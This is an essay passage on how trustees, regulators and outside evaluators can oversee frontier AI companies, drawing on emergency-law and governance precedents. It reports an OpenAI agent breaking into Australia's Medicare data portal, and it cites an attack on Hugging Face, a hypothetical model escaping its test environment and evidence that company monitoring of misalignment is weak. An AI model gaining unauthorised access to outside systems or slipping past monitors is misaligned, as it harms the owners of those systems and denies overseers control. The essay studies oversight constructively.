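By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals to fill this gap, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones.

The bills differ in when the regulator would act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Its regulator would handle every major release and quickly gain experience, so this power is closer to ordinary licensing than to a reserve power. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, in its revised form, would set no binding federal safety standards, so its power to block would be less tied to other regulation. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would go further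 than either by letting the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also place government evaluators inside companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time at the present pace of AI development.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026. It would let the government block risky training, so control would begin before release and cover the sort of internal danger that OpenAI encountered. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei does not support a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company would benefit from rules it had helped to write. The objection has some merit, since large developers can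 bear the costs of compliance and delay more easily than small ones. But the plan would also subject Anthropic to a government veto that it does not face now, and Anthropic's own trust cannot substitute for that veto because it has no authority over other companies.

### The holders compared

The table sets out the position in early December 2026.

| Holder | What it can do, and against whom | Who appoints it | Who can override or resist it | Use so far |
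|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors; veto Risk Reports that rely heavily on comparisons with other developers | Existing trustees | Employees, over the designated seat, if the nominating committee objects; 85 per cent of common stock can end the trust | Several appointments; no publicly known removal or veto |
| OpenAI Foundation's board | Appoint and remove the OpenAI company's directors; refuse major changes to its structure | Existing Foundation directors | Courts; most of its members also sit on the company's board | Appointments; no publicly known removal since the 2025 restructuring |
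| Safety and Security Committee | Require safeguards or halt an OpenAI release | The Foundation's board | The Foundation's board, after notice to California | Two formal requests for delay; no publicly known order to halt |
| Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Examine major changes at OpenAI in advance and go to court over its commitments | Voters in each state | Courts | Obtained the 2025 commitments |
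| European Commission | Restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model in the EU | EU governments and the European Parliament | The EU's Court of Justice | In force only since 2 August 2026 |
| US president, under emergency statutes | Compel or redirect production; block foreign transactions; close communications facilities in wartime | Voters, through the Electoral College | Courts and Congress | Threat against Anthropic in February 2026 |
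| Regulator under the three congressional proposals | Block dangerous frontier models from any developer the law covers | Would depend on the final law | Would depend on the final law | Does not exist |

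## Defining when the power may be used and what it allows

Anyone who drafts a reserve power has to settle who may start the process, what the trigger is, how sure the holder must be, what the holder may then do, what happens if the holder does nothing, and when the measure ends. In American emergency law, the rules for ending measures have caused at least as much trouble as the rules for triggering them, even though the trigger looks like the most important of these choices.

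### Who starts the process

A drafter can give the holder a power to initiate, so that nothing happens until the holder acts, or require the overseen party to get the holder's consent before going ahead. Anthropic's trust has both kinds of power. It must take the initiative to remove a director, and certain Risk Reports need its approval.

Requiring consent gives the holder of a power practice because the party it oversees has to bring it cases. A company that needs approval must explain its plan, supply documents and answer questions. The holder's members read the file, argue about it and sometimes ask for changes. If this happens three times a year, they will have handled fifteen cases after five years, and refusing the sixteenth will be an unusual result of a familiar procedure. A holder that can only initiate action has to notice the problem unaided, build a case from outside and persuade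 its members to act after several years of inactivity. At each step, it is easier to wait another month. The holder also has to justify interfering, whereas under a consent rule the company has to justify its plan.

Requiring consent has drawbacks. Members who have approved fifteen plans may approve the next from habit. The overseen party may also relabel its plans so that they no longer need approval, as American presidents did with treaties. And if everything needs consent, the holder will spend its time on routine approvals. It therefore makes sense to require consent for only a few important events each year, and to let the holder act on its own initiative when something happens that the drafter didn't foresee.

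In the United States, companies planning a large merger must generally notify the government and then wait, usually for 30 days. Officials can extend the wait by demanding more information, but they normally have to go to court to block the deal. They demand more information in only a few per cent of cases, but they look at every notified merger, so the staff who handle a dangerous one have had regular practice on harmless ones.

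### Fixed and discretionary triggers

A fixed trigger is a measurable event, such as a bank's capital falling below a set ratio. With a discretionary trigger, the holder of the power judges whether circumstances are serious enough to use it.

The argument for fixed triggers is that people who hold a power may otherwise wait too long to use it. During the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, supervisors let insolvent lenders stay open, hoping they would recover, and the losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 by tying supervisory action to a series of capital ratios. When a bank's tangible equity falls to 2 per cent of its assets, regulators must generally close it or take it over within 90 days. Because the rule requires action, supervisors who dislike confrontation do not have to decide to start one, and bankers cannot easily complain of being singled out.

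But a fixed trigger detects only what its drafter thought to measure. Silicon Valley Bank counted as well capitalised shortly before it failed in March 2023 because the official ratios left out most of the losses on its bonds. This problem is worse for AI. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. But developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing, so a threshold that was sensible when legislators chose it can soon miss dangerous models. Companies can also aim to stay just below it.

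A discretionary trigger can cover surprises, but the holder has to take responsibility for saying that the moment has come, and people who expect criticism for saying so will find reasons to wait. Combining fixed and discretionary triggers works better than using either alone. Listed events oblige the holder to meet, look at the evidence and record a decision, but the holder chooses what to do next and may also act on events that aren't on the list. This keeps a timid holder from putting off the decision, without forcing drastic action just because a measurement changed.

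### How sure the holder must be

Suppose a holder reviews a company at regular intervals, and 10 of every 1,000 review periods contain a real crisis. The trigger catches 90 per cent of crises and fires falsely in 5 per cent of quiet periods. It therefore gives 9 true alarms in the 10 crisis periods and about 50 false ones in the 990 quiet periods, so only about 15 per cent of its alarms are real. Most alarms are false, even though the trigger is fairly accurate, because quiet periods far outnumber crises.

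If each period is a quarter of a year, 1,000 of them last 250 years. The holder gets an alarm about every four years and a true one about every 28. A trustee who serves for five years will probably see one alarm, and it will probably be false. (A faster-moving industry might have more crises than this, which would improve the odds.)

Now suppose every alarm leads to an outside test with the same error rates as the trigger, and the test's mistakes are independent of the trigger's.

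| | Crisis periods | Quiet periods | Share that are real crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| All review periods | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| The trigger fires | 9 | about 50 | about 15% |
| The outside test confirms the alarm | about 8 | 2 or 3 | about 77% |

With the second check, the holder misses about one more crisis per 1,000 periods but avoids most of the false alarms. This result depends heavily on the check being independent of the trigger. If the outside tester relies on the same company figures that set off the trigger, the test will tend to repeat the trigger's mistakes.

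A legal standard of proof should follow the same progression. A drafter can require reasonable suspicion, proof that a danger is more likely than not, or something close to certainty. A 15 per cent chance of a crisis is more than enough to justify asking questions, but it falls well short of "more likely than not". The case would meet that standard after the outside test. A high standard for every step would stop the holder from gathering the evidence needed to meet it, while a low one would let the holder dismiss directors over an alarm that is probably false. The certainty required for the most drastic step should also depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

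### Graduated options

The same arithmetic supports starting with steps that do little harm if the alarm is false. A holder that dismissed a company's directors at every alarm would be wrong about 50 times and right 9 times over 250 years, and it would lose its standing long before the ninth correct dismissal. If it instead imposed a two-week delay each time, the false alarms would cause about 100 weeks of delay over the same period. It could start with written questions, then order a short delay, then an outside test, and only then restrict a model, halt it or replace the people in charge.

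Minor steps also give the body that holds the power some practice, because it will use them on false alarms as well as real problems. Most cases are doubtful at first, and a body whose only option is to dismiss the board is likely to do nothing at that stage.

The overseen party could use the early steps to gain time by answering questions slowly, disputing the tester's credentials and releasing the model before the test is finished. So each step needs a deadline, any delay to the release must last until the test result arrives, and a refusal to cooperate should justify the next step. The holder of the power also needs permission to skip steps when harm is imminent. If a model has already escaped from its test environment, for example, the holder should not have to spend two weeks on correspondence before acting.

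### Defaults and expiry dates

A consent rule has to specify what happens if the holder does not reply. If silence counts as approval after a deadline, a short-staffed or distracted holder loses its power without anyone deciding that it should. If silence counts as refusal, a vacancy or a quarrel among the members can stop a company's work indefinitely, and investors will press to drop the rule. The better default is the one whose mistakes are easier to undo. A company can resume a training run after an unnecessary pause, but it cannot recall a model's weights once others have downloaded them, so silence might reasonably block an open release for longer than an internal experiment. To prevent an indefinite block, the drafter can have the question go to a named substitute after a second deadline.

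A measure with an expiry date lapses unless somebody renews it, and who can renew it matters most. If the holder of the power can do so with a signature, the expiry date adds paperwork but little restraint. If another body must agree, the holder has to keep showing that the measure is needed, which may discourage it from acting at all. Britain and the United States have emergency laws that lean toward opposite extremes on who controls renewal.

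### The Civil Contingencies Act: strict conditions and no use

Part 2 of Britain's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* gives ministers a dormant emergency power to make any provision that an act of Parliament could ordinarily make, according to the Institute for Government's *Government emergency powers and coronavirus*. The power is broad, but ministers can use it only if an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur, new provision is necessary to deal with it, and the need is urgent. The Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to security. Any regulations ministers make under it must also be proportionate and compatible with human rights law.

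The UK government did not use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 against Covid-19, even though a pandemic that threatened hundreds of thousands of lives seems to be what the Act was for. The reasons appear in a memo that the Civil Contingencies Secretariat wrote on 27 February 2020, *Covid-19 and the Civil Contingencies Act (2004)* (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2025).

The officials doubted that the need met the Act's test of urgency. They expected about eight weeks' notice of the pandemic's peak, and under the government's own guidance ministers had to use a bill if Parliament could pass one quickly enough. A court could also have struck down emergency regulations, but not an act of Parliament, so the government might have lost its powers in the middle of the outbreak. Both Houses would have had to approve the regulations within seven days. The regulations would have lapsed after 30 days at most,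 and ministers would then have had to make new ones and win both votes again. If Parliament was in recess, it would have had to return within five days.

One of the reasons was that nobody had ever used Part 2. The officials had no idea how the courts would treat it, and they warned that a first use might look like an "overreaction or failure to prepare". This differs somewhat from the atrophy Vermeule describes, because uncertainty about whether the power would hold up in court was enough to deter ministers, even if they didn't believe that using it was wrong. By avoiding it, they left the next government with the same uncertainty.

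The strict conditions worked in one respect, because they directed ministers towards a bill, and Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act within a week in March 2020. But ministers imposed the lockdown through regulations under a public health law of 1984, whose urgent procedure gave them much longer to obtain approval than the 2004 Act would have. The regulations for England took effect on 26 March, and the House of Commons did not debate them until 4 May. A UK Parliament committee later complained that ministers had brought in the most significant new laws as secondary legislation, "often without prior approval from Parliament". Lent (2020), in *We have special legislation to cope with crises like Covid*, had already asked whether ministers avoided the 2004 Act because of its emphasis on scrutiny.

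The memo shows that the scrutiny rules counted against using the Act. It does not prove that ministers wanted to escape scrutiny, since a bill would also have gone before Parliament. Strict safeguards on one power protect nobody if the holder can do the same thing with another power that has weaker safeguards. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027 Call for Views* (2026) still describes Part 2 as a last resort. If the government wants Part 2 to be usable as a last resort, it could align the approval deadlines in the two laws, so that choosing the older law no longer gives ministers extra weeks to get approval.

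### The National Emergencies Act: easy to start and hard to end

A similar worry about unchecked power led to the US National Emergencies Act of 1976. Little recounts for History.com that a Senate committee had found four outdated emergencies still in effect, including one that Franklin Roosevelt declared over the banks in 1933. Congress ended them and set a procedure for future declarations.

The procedure does not define an emergency. A president who declares one gains access to powers in roughly 150 statutory provisions, each with its own terms. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which takes only a notice. Since the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in 1983, Congress can end an emergency only with the president's agreement or a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

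The number of emergencies has grown accordingly. Chachko's *Learning Resources and the New Emergency Law* counts 54 in force in 2026, up from 30 in 2013. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations since 1979, of which presidents had made or renewed 47 in the year to 24 June 2026. It also lists a few that no president seems to have ended or renewed, such as the swine flu emergency of 2009, and these may account for much of the difference between 54 and 47. The oldest emergency still in force, over Iran, dates from November 1979, and President Trump renewed it in November 2025.

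Most of these declarations are less alarming than they sound, because they support sanctions on foreign governments, warlords and traffickers, and "emergency" is little more than the legal form that such sanctions take. But declarations on purely domestic or mixed matters, such as immigration and supply chains, have become more common. Chachko finds sixteen in the last fifteen years, thirteen of them in the last five. In *One Emergency After Another*, Diamond (2026) counted presidential orders that mention an emergency but do not rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main sanctions law. In the first year of his second term, Trump issued about as many as any predecessor since 2000 had issued in a whole presidency. The count is crude because it relies on a word search, and Diamond notes that it misses some uses of emergency powers. Still, earlier presidents had the same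 legal freedom and used it less, so much of the restraint that people credited to the Act must have come from the presidents themselves.

The 1983 ruling only partly explains why the Act's provisions for ending an emergency are weak. The Act also requires each chamber to meet every six months to consider whether an emergency should continue, but Congress ignored this duty for four decades, and emergencies continued without the reviews. Congress ended the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023 with a resolution that President Biden signed, but its 2019 resolution to end President Trump's emergency over the border wall failed after he vetoed it.

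Courts have recently done more. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the sanctions law did not allow the president to impose tariffs. That law lets a president "regulate" imports during an emergency, but Congress had always granted tariff powers explicitly and with limits. Chachko cites an official estimate that the government would have to refund about $166 billion.

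The ruling removed a measure but did not end the emergency. On 24 March Trump renewed the emergency over trade deficits that he had used to justify many of the tariffs. Diamond explains that courts often treat the declaration of an emergency as a political question, which they will not decide. Judges are much more comfortable comparing an action with the words of a statute than telling a president that there is no emergency, especially when the statute does not define the term.

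Three of the six justices in the ruling also found it significant that no president had used the law for tariffs in the half century since Congress passed it. Amy Coney Barrett was one of them, although she had earlier criticized "use it or lose it" reasoning. Her positions are compatible because that criticism concerned a legislature's own authority, whereas here a president claimed authority that Congress might never have delegated. This gives drafters a reason to name drastic measures explicitly. If Congress gave an official power to "regulate" frontier models in an emergency and nobody used it for twenty years, a company ordered to stop a training run would have a good argument that the power did not extend that far. Chachko would add a presumption against the official, that a broad emergency law does not override a specific law on the same subject.

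The usual proposal for repairing the 1976 Act is to make emergency declarations expire unless Congress approves them. The Cato Institute suggested in 2022 that they should expire after about 20 days without approval, and that Congress should also have to approve each yearly renewal. Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, urged Congress in November to begin enacting constraints. Under the Cato proposal, a president could still respond to an attack or an epidemic within hours, but would need Congress's approval to continue. The period shouldn't be too short, because a seven-day deadline in Britain helped to deter officials from using emergency powers. Twenty days seems a sensible compromise, provided that Congress also prevents a president from declaring the same emergency again when the period ends.

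### Whether to repeal an unused power

Some reformers would rather remove a dormant power than repair it. Australia debated this choice over section 11 of its Reserve Bank Act 1959, which lets the treasurer override the central bank but has never been used. If the treasurer and the bank cannot agree on monetary policy, the treasurer can recommend a policy to the Governor-General, who acts on ministers' advice and can impose the policy by order. The treasurer must then give Parliament the order, the government's reasons and the bank's statement within 15 sitting days.

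In 2023, an independent review of the bank proposed abolishing the power. The main argument was that a central bank is not fully independent if a politician can overrule it, and that people who doubt its independence may expect higher inflation. The treasurer, Jim Chalmers, introduced a bill to carry out the proposal. Critics, including Paul Keating and Peter Costello, former treasurers from opposing parties, replied that elected politicians should keep the last word over an unelected board in an extreme case.

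Later events supported both sides. In September 2024 the Greens, whose votes the government needed in the Senate, demanded that Chalmers use the power to force a cut in interest rates. The unused power had attracted political pressure, as the reformers feared. But Chalmers refused, and the requirement to publish the bank's objections would have made agreeing politically damaging. Parliament passed other reforms to the bank that November and kept the override.

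A useful test in such disputes is how quickly anyone could recreate the power. A parliament with a willing majority can do so fast, as Britain's did in March 2020, so Australia would have risked fairly little by repealing section 11. But a trustee body that gives up an unused power over a company will probably need the company's agreement to get it back, and it will be asking when the company has most reason to refuse.

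## Keeping the holder informed

A trustee body that may act once in ten years gets most of its information about the party it oversees from that party. Managers have reasons to report little, since a frank report could prompt an intervention and even a harmless one takes up staff time. Without lying, they can send bad news a month late, put it on page 90 of a long document, or leave it out because they sincerely think it too minor to pass on. OpenAI's directors complained that management had not kept them informed before the crisis of 2023, and monarchs made the same complaint long before that.

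### Bagehot's three rights

In *The English Constitution* (1867), the journalist Walter Bagehot wrote that a British monarch had "the right to be consulted, the right to encourage, the right to warn". He was explaining how monarchs could influence ministers they could no longer overrule, but these rights also keep the holder of a rarely used power informed. Ministers have to explain a plan to consult the monarch about it, and the monarch needs to know the details to give a useful warning. The monarch still receives cabinet papers and normally meets the prime minister every week. Because these meetings are routine, the monarch can ask an awkward question without signalling a crisis.

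Bagehot also expected the monarch's knowledge to build up. Ministers came and went, and a monarch who had read the papers throughout could remind a new minister how a similar policy had turned out fourteen years before.

Queen Victoria had to fight to be kept informed. Her foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, sent dispatches abroad before she had read them and changed drafts that she had approved. In August 1850 she wrote a memorandum demanding that he say clearly what he proposed, leave approved measures alone and send her drafts in time to read them. Palmerston promised to comply. But in December 1851, without consulting the queen or the cabinet, he told the French ambassador that he approved of Louis-Napoleon's coup, and the prime minister dismissed him. Victoria's demand for information had force because the prime minister was able and willing to punish Palmerston for ignoring it.

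A trustee body could easily copy most of this. Its members could receive the same papers as the directors, meet the chief executive and the head of safety every month, and put any warning in writing. But regular private contact makes people comfortable with each other, and trustees who have repeatedly encouraged a plan will find it hard to condemn later. Consultation also covers only what the people being overseen think to bring up.

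### Singapore's president and the missing valuation

In 1991 Singapore changed its constitution to let voters elect the president directly and to give the president a veto over spending from "past reserves", the savings that earlier governments had built up. The veto was meant to stop a future government from squandering them. Ong Teng Cheong, a former deputy prime minister, won the first direct election in 1993.

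A president cannot tell whether a government is drawing on past reserves without knowing what those reserves are. The constitution entitled the president to any information available to the cabinet, and it obliged ministers and senior officials to answer questions about the reserves. But halfway through his six-year term, Ong still had no full account of them. The state's land and buildings were the hardest to account for. The accountant-general's office told him that putting a dollar value on them would take 56 man-years.

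Nine or ten officials could have done that work within one presidential term. Ong settled for a list of properties without values. He later said that it took months to arrive and was incomplete. In 1998 he learned from a newspaper that the government planned to sell the Post Office Savings Bank, whose reserves he was supposed to protect. He made his complaints public in July 1999, shortly before he left office.

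The government had a reasonable case for refusing the valuation. Property values go out of date quickly, and a government that sells land at a fair price has only exchanged one asset for another. A complete list would also have shown that a building had gone, though not whether the price was fair. But Ong did not get a complete list. His information right failed because it covered only information the government already had, and nobody had compiled what he needed. An information right therefore needs an accompanying duty to keep the relevant records in usable form before anyone asks for them.

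A government white paper published in July 1999 set out how to define the reserves and which transactions would count as drawing on them. Constitutional changes in 2016 enlarged the president's council of advisers from six members to eight and required the president to consult it on all decisions about the reserves. Presidents have approved withdrawals, first in the financial crisis of 2009 and then on a much larger scale during the pandemic. The government asked openly in those cases, so outsiders can't tell whether a president would now notice a withdrawal that the government had not disclosed.

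### An editor's resignation at the Wall Street Journal

Ong had time to keep asking, but the special committee at Dow Jones, publisher of the Wall Street Journal, heard about the event it was supposed to control only after it was over.

Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation bought Dow Jones, the publisher of the Wall Street Journal, in December 2007. To reassure the family that was selling control, it agreed to get approval from a committee of five outsiders before appointing or removing the Journal's managing editor. The managing editor, Marcus Brauchli, resigned in April 2008, telling his staff that the new owners should have an editor of their choosing. The committee found out after he and the company had settled the terms of his departure.

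The company needed the committee's consent to remove an editor, which was a strong power on paper, but Brauchli had resigned. Even if the committee had concluded that the owners had pushed him out, it could not make him come back. The drafters had tied the committee's role to the formal removal, but the important conversations took place weeks earlier. A duty to tell the committee as soon as anyone discussed the editor's departure would have given it a chance to ask Brauchli in private whether he wanted to go.

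The committee then protested publicly and pressed for earlier notice in future, but its power stayed the same. In May it approved Murdoch's choice of successor, Robert Thomson.

### Trustees with reasons not to know

Holders do not always want to be informed. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks packaged home loans into pools and sold investors securities backed by the repayments. The sellers promised that the loans met certain standards and had to buy back any that did not. Each pool had a trustee, usually another large bank, that could enforce this promise for the investors.

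The trustee had few duties before a default, most of them clerical. After a default, it had to act as a prudent person would in managing their own affairs. Contracts commonly added that the trustee counted as knowing of a default only if a responsible officer actually knew of it or somebody had sent written notice. So a trustee that discovered a default took on difficult work and legal risk for no extra pay, and might have to sue banks that could hire it for other deals.

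This incentive was strong because trustees' fees were small compared with the cost of a full review. Trustees often earned about 0.01 per cent of a pool's value each year, or less. On a pool of $500 million, that is $50,000. If the pool held 3,000 loans and checking each file cost $300 (an invented but modest figure), a full review would have cost $900,000, or eighteen years of fees.

Investors could instruct a trustee to act, but they usually needed a quarter of the votes in a pool and had to cover the trustee's costs. They often did not know who the other investors were, and they could not see the loan files. But when 22 large institutions organised and pressed their trustee, Bank of New York Mellon, it negotiated an $8.5 billion settlement in 2011 over loans made by Countrywide. Many investors in other pools sued their trustees for doing nothing, with mixed success. A New York appeals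 court held in 2016 that, before a default, a trustee had no duty to look for breaches.

In 2014 the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted rules that deal with the incentive directly. Many publicly registered deals must now have an independent reviewer, who is paid to examine the loans if late payments pass a set level and investors vote for a review. The level of late payments is published, so nobody can avoid knowing when the first condition is met. The rules have applied to few new mortgage pools, because they don't cover private sales to institutions, which is how banks have mostly sold the pools.

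People drafting the rules for an AI company's trustees could easily repeat the original mistake. If trustees are liable only for what they actually knew, and learning more brings duties without money or staff, they are safest asking few questions. Trustees need a duty to inquire and a budget for it.

### Information rights and deadlines for reporting

An information right lets the holder demand documents, but the holder has to know what to ask for. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is entitled to advance notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. That would cover a merger but probably not an agent that misbehaved during a test. An overseen company can also answer only the literal question, or send ten thousand pages for the holder to search. Going to court over an incomplete answer takes months, so the right works better if delay hurts the company, for example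 because it cannot release a model until it hands over the documents.

If developers have a duty to report named events, the holder of an oversight power doesn't need to ask about them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives signatories between 2 and 15 days to report incidents to the AI Office, depending on the harm.

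Such duties share the weakness that the company decides whether something counts. A dispute over another part of SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, shows how much discretion this gives the company. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure such independence. A company could use similar reasoning to conclude, perhaps sincerely, that it had nothing to report.

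The definitions can also miss important events. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Nobody was hurt, so a rule like SB 53's might not have required a report. A trustee body would want to know that its company's agent had broken into a government system, because another breach might do more harm.

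A deadline that runs from discovery also rewards slow discovery. A company with poor monitoring may meet a 15-day deadline and still report three months after the event. It would be better to start the deadline period at the first internal alert, even an unconfirmed one, and accept that many reports will turn out to concern nothing serious.

These laws require companies to report to governments. The holder of a power over a company needs the same reports, and the simplest fix is to require the company to send the holder a copy of each one on the same day. The holder's own list of reportable events should be longer than the law's. It could include any case in which an agent gains access to an outside system without permission, any decision to resume a test that staff had stopped, and the resignation of anyone in charge of safety.

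### The holder's own staff

A trustee with another full-time job cannot work through reports and incident logs, so even two or three trust employees to read them would make a large difference. These employees would know which questions went unanswered last quarter, and they could talk to engineers without turning every conversation into a formal inquiry. The OpenAI Foundation still has no publicly known staff for this work.

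Staff of this kind still depend on the company for access, and they may come to adopt its views. American bank regulators have long faced this problem because they keep examiners inside the largest banks. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. He found that examiners had deferred to the banks and depended on their goodwill for information. Rotating staff between companies reduces the risk, but only a few companies build frontier models and each works differently, so a trust that rotated its staff often would lose much of what they had learned.

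### Employees and the dismissals at OpenAI

Employees usually know about a problem first. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against staff who work on the most serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with authority to investigate, but its list does not include outside evaluators.

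Events at OpenAI in October 2026 show why this gap matters. The company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who then wrote to its Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said the handling of the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and to work with outsiders as they used to. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable to human monitors. He said he did so in discussion with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang had opened a sensitive email in an executive's account, which the company had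 given her access to for recruiting. She said she reported this within minutes.

OpenAI, by contrast, said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details. Korbak said the company had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR.

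Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and both accounts may be partly true. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and the researchers wrote that policies for the Hugging Face investigation were still developing while they worked. But if the remaining employees think that talking to an evaluator could get them fired, they will say less, even if OpenAI had good grounds in all three cases. The letter asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A written rule would also help OpenAI, which could then point to the rule that someone had broken.

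The researchers reached the committee only after losing their jobs, and in a letter that the press could read. A holder needs to hear from such people earlier and in private. The holder could give every employee a named contact outside management, and require the company to notify the holder before dismissing anyone who works on safety, though the company would still make the decision. Some employees will misuse any protected channel to pursue a grievance or save a failing career, so the holder also needs staff who can check employees' claims.

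### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for having them. Outside testers used to see a model shortly before its release, but some of the worst risks arise during development or when a company uses a model internally. The Hugging Face attack was an example, and tests on a finished model could not have caught it. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it benefits if companies accept this argument, but the argument is sound. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and nobody can assess those risks by testing the model alone.

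In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators employee-like access, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun work on these terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic provides the METR team with workspace and equipment. OpenAI followed a month later, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors.

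The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with two of the OpenAI agreements. The information on Anthropic comes from 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, and Boero (2026), *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The information on OpenAI comes from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

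| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools and systems, on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with selected evaluations and transcripts |
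| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports; claims based on talks with employees need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | Transluce controls the text but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require some redactions; METR can disclose that it did | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for non-public information; Transluce can disclose any meaningful effect on its conclusions |

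Anthropic's terms on access are clearly better than OpenAI's. Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any further requests. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, and must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its team. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for such assessments, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

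The dismissed researchers feared in October that OpenAI would use their case to justify "much more limited access and scope". The November terms are more limited than Altman's promise, but that does not prove a connection, because a company opening its systems to four outside organisations at once has ordinary security reasons to begin cautiously. Some of the work also looks valuable. In the first phase of its OpenAI assessment, METR will set its own priorities within the agreed scope and look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that existing monitors may have missed.

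Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that even METR's broader access at Anthropic amounts to little, because METR is too close to the company socially, has too few people, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took the equivalent of only two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, with about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment for the assessment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

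METR cannot stop Anthropic from doing anything, as Gyges rightly says, but a trustee body that already has a power mainly needs somebody to tell it the truth. METR has been willing to publish unwelcome conclusions. Its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic's freedom to end the arrangement would also matter less if METR had to tell the trustees immediately about any loss of access, because the withdrawal itself would then warn them.

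### What redaction removes

METR's October review examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public version, including trustees, would therefore probably have overestimated the monitoring.

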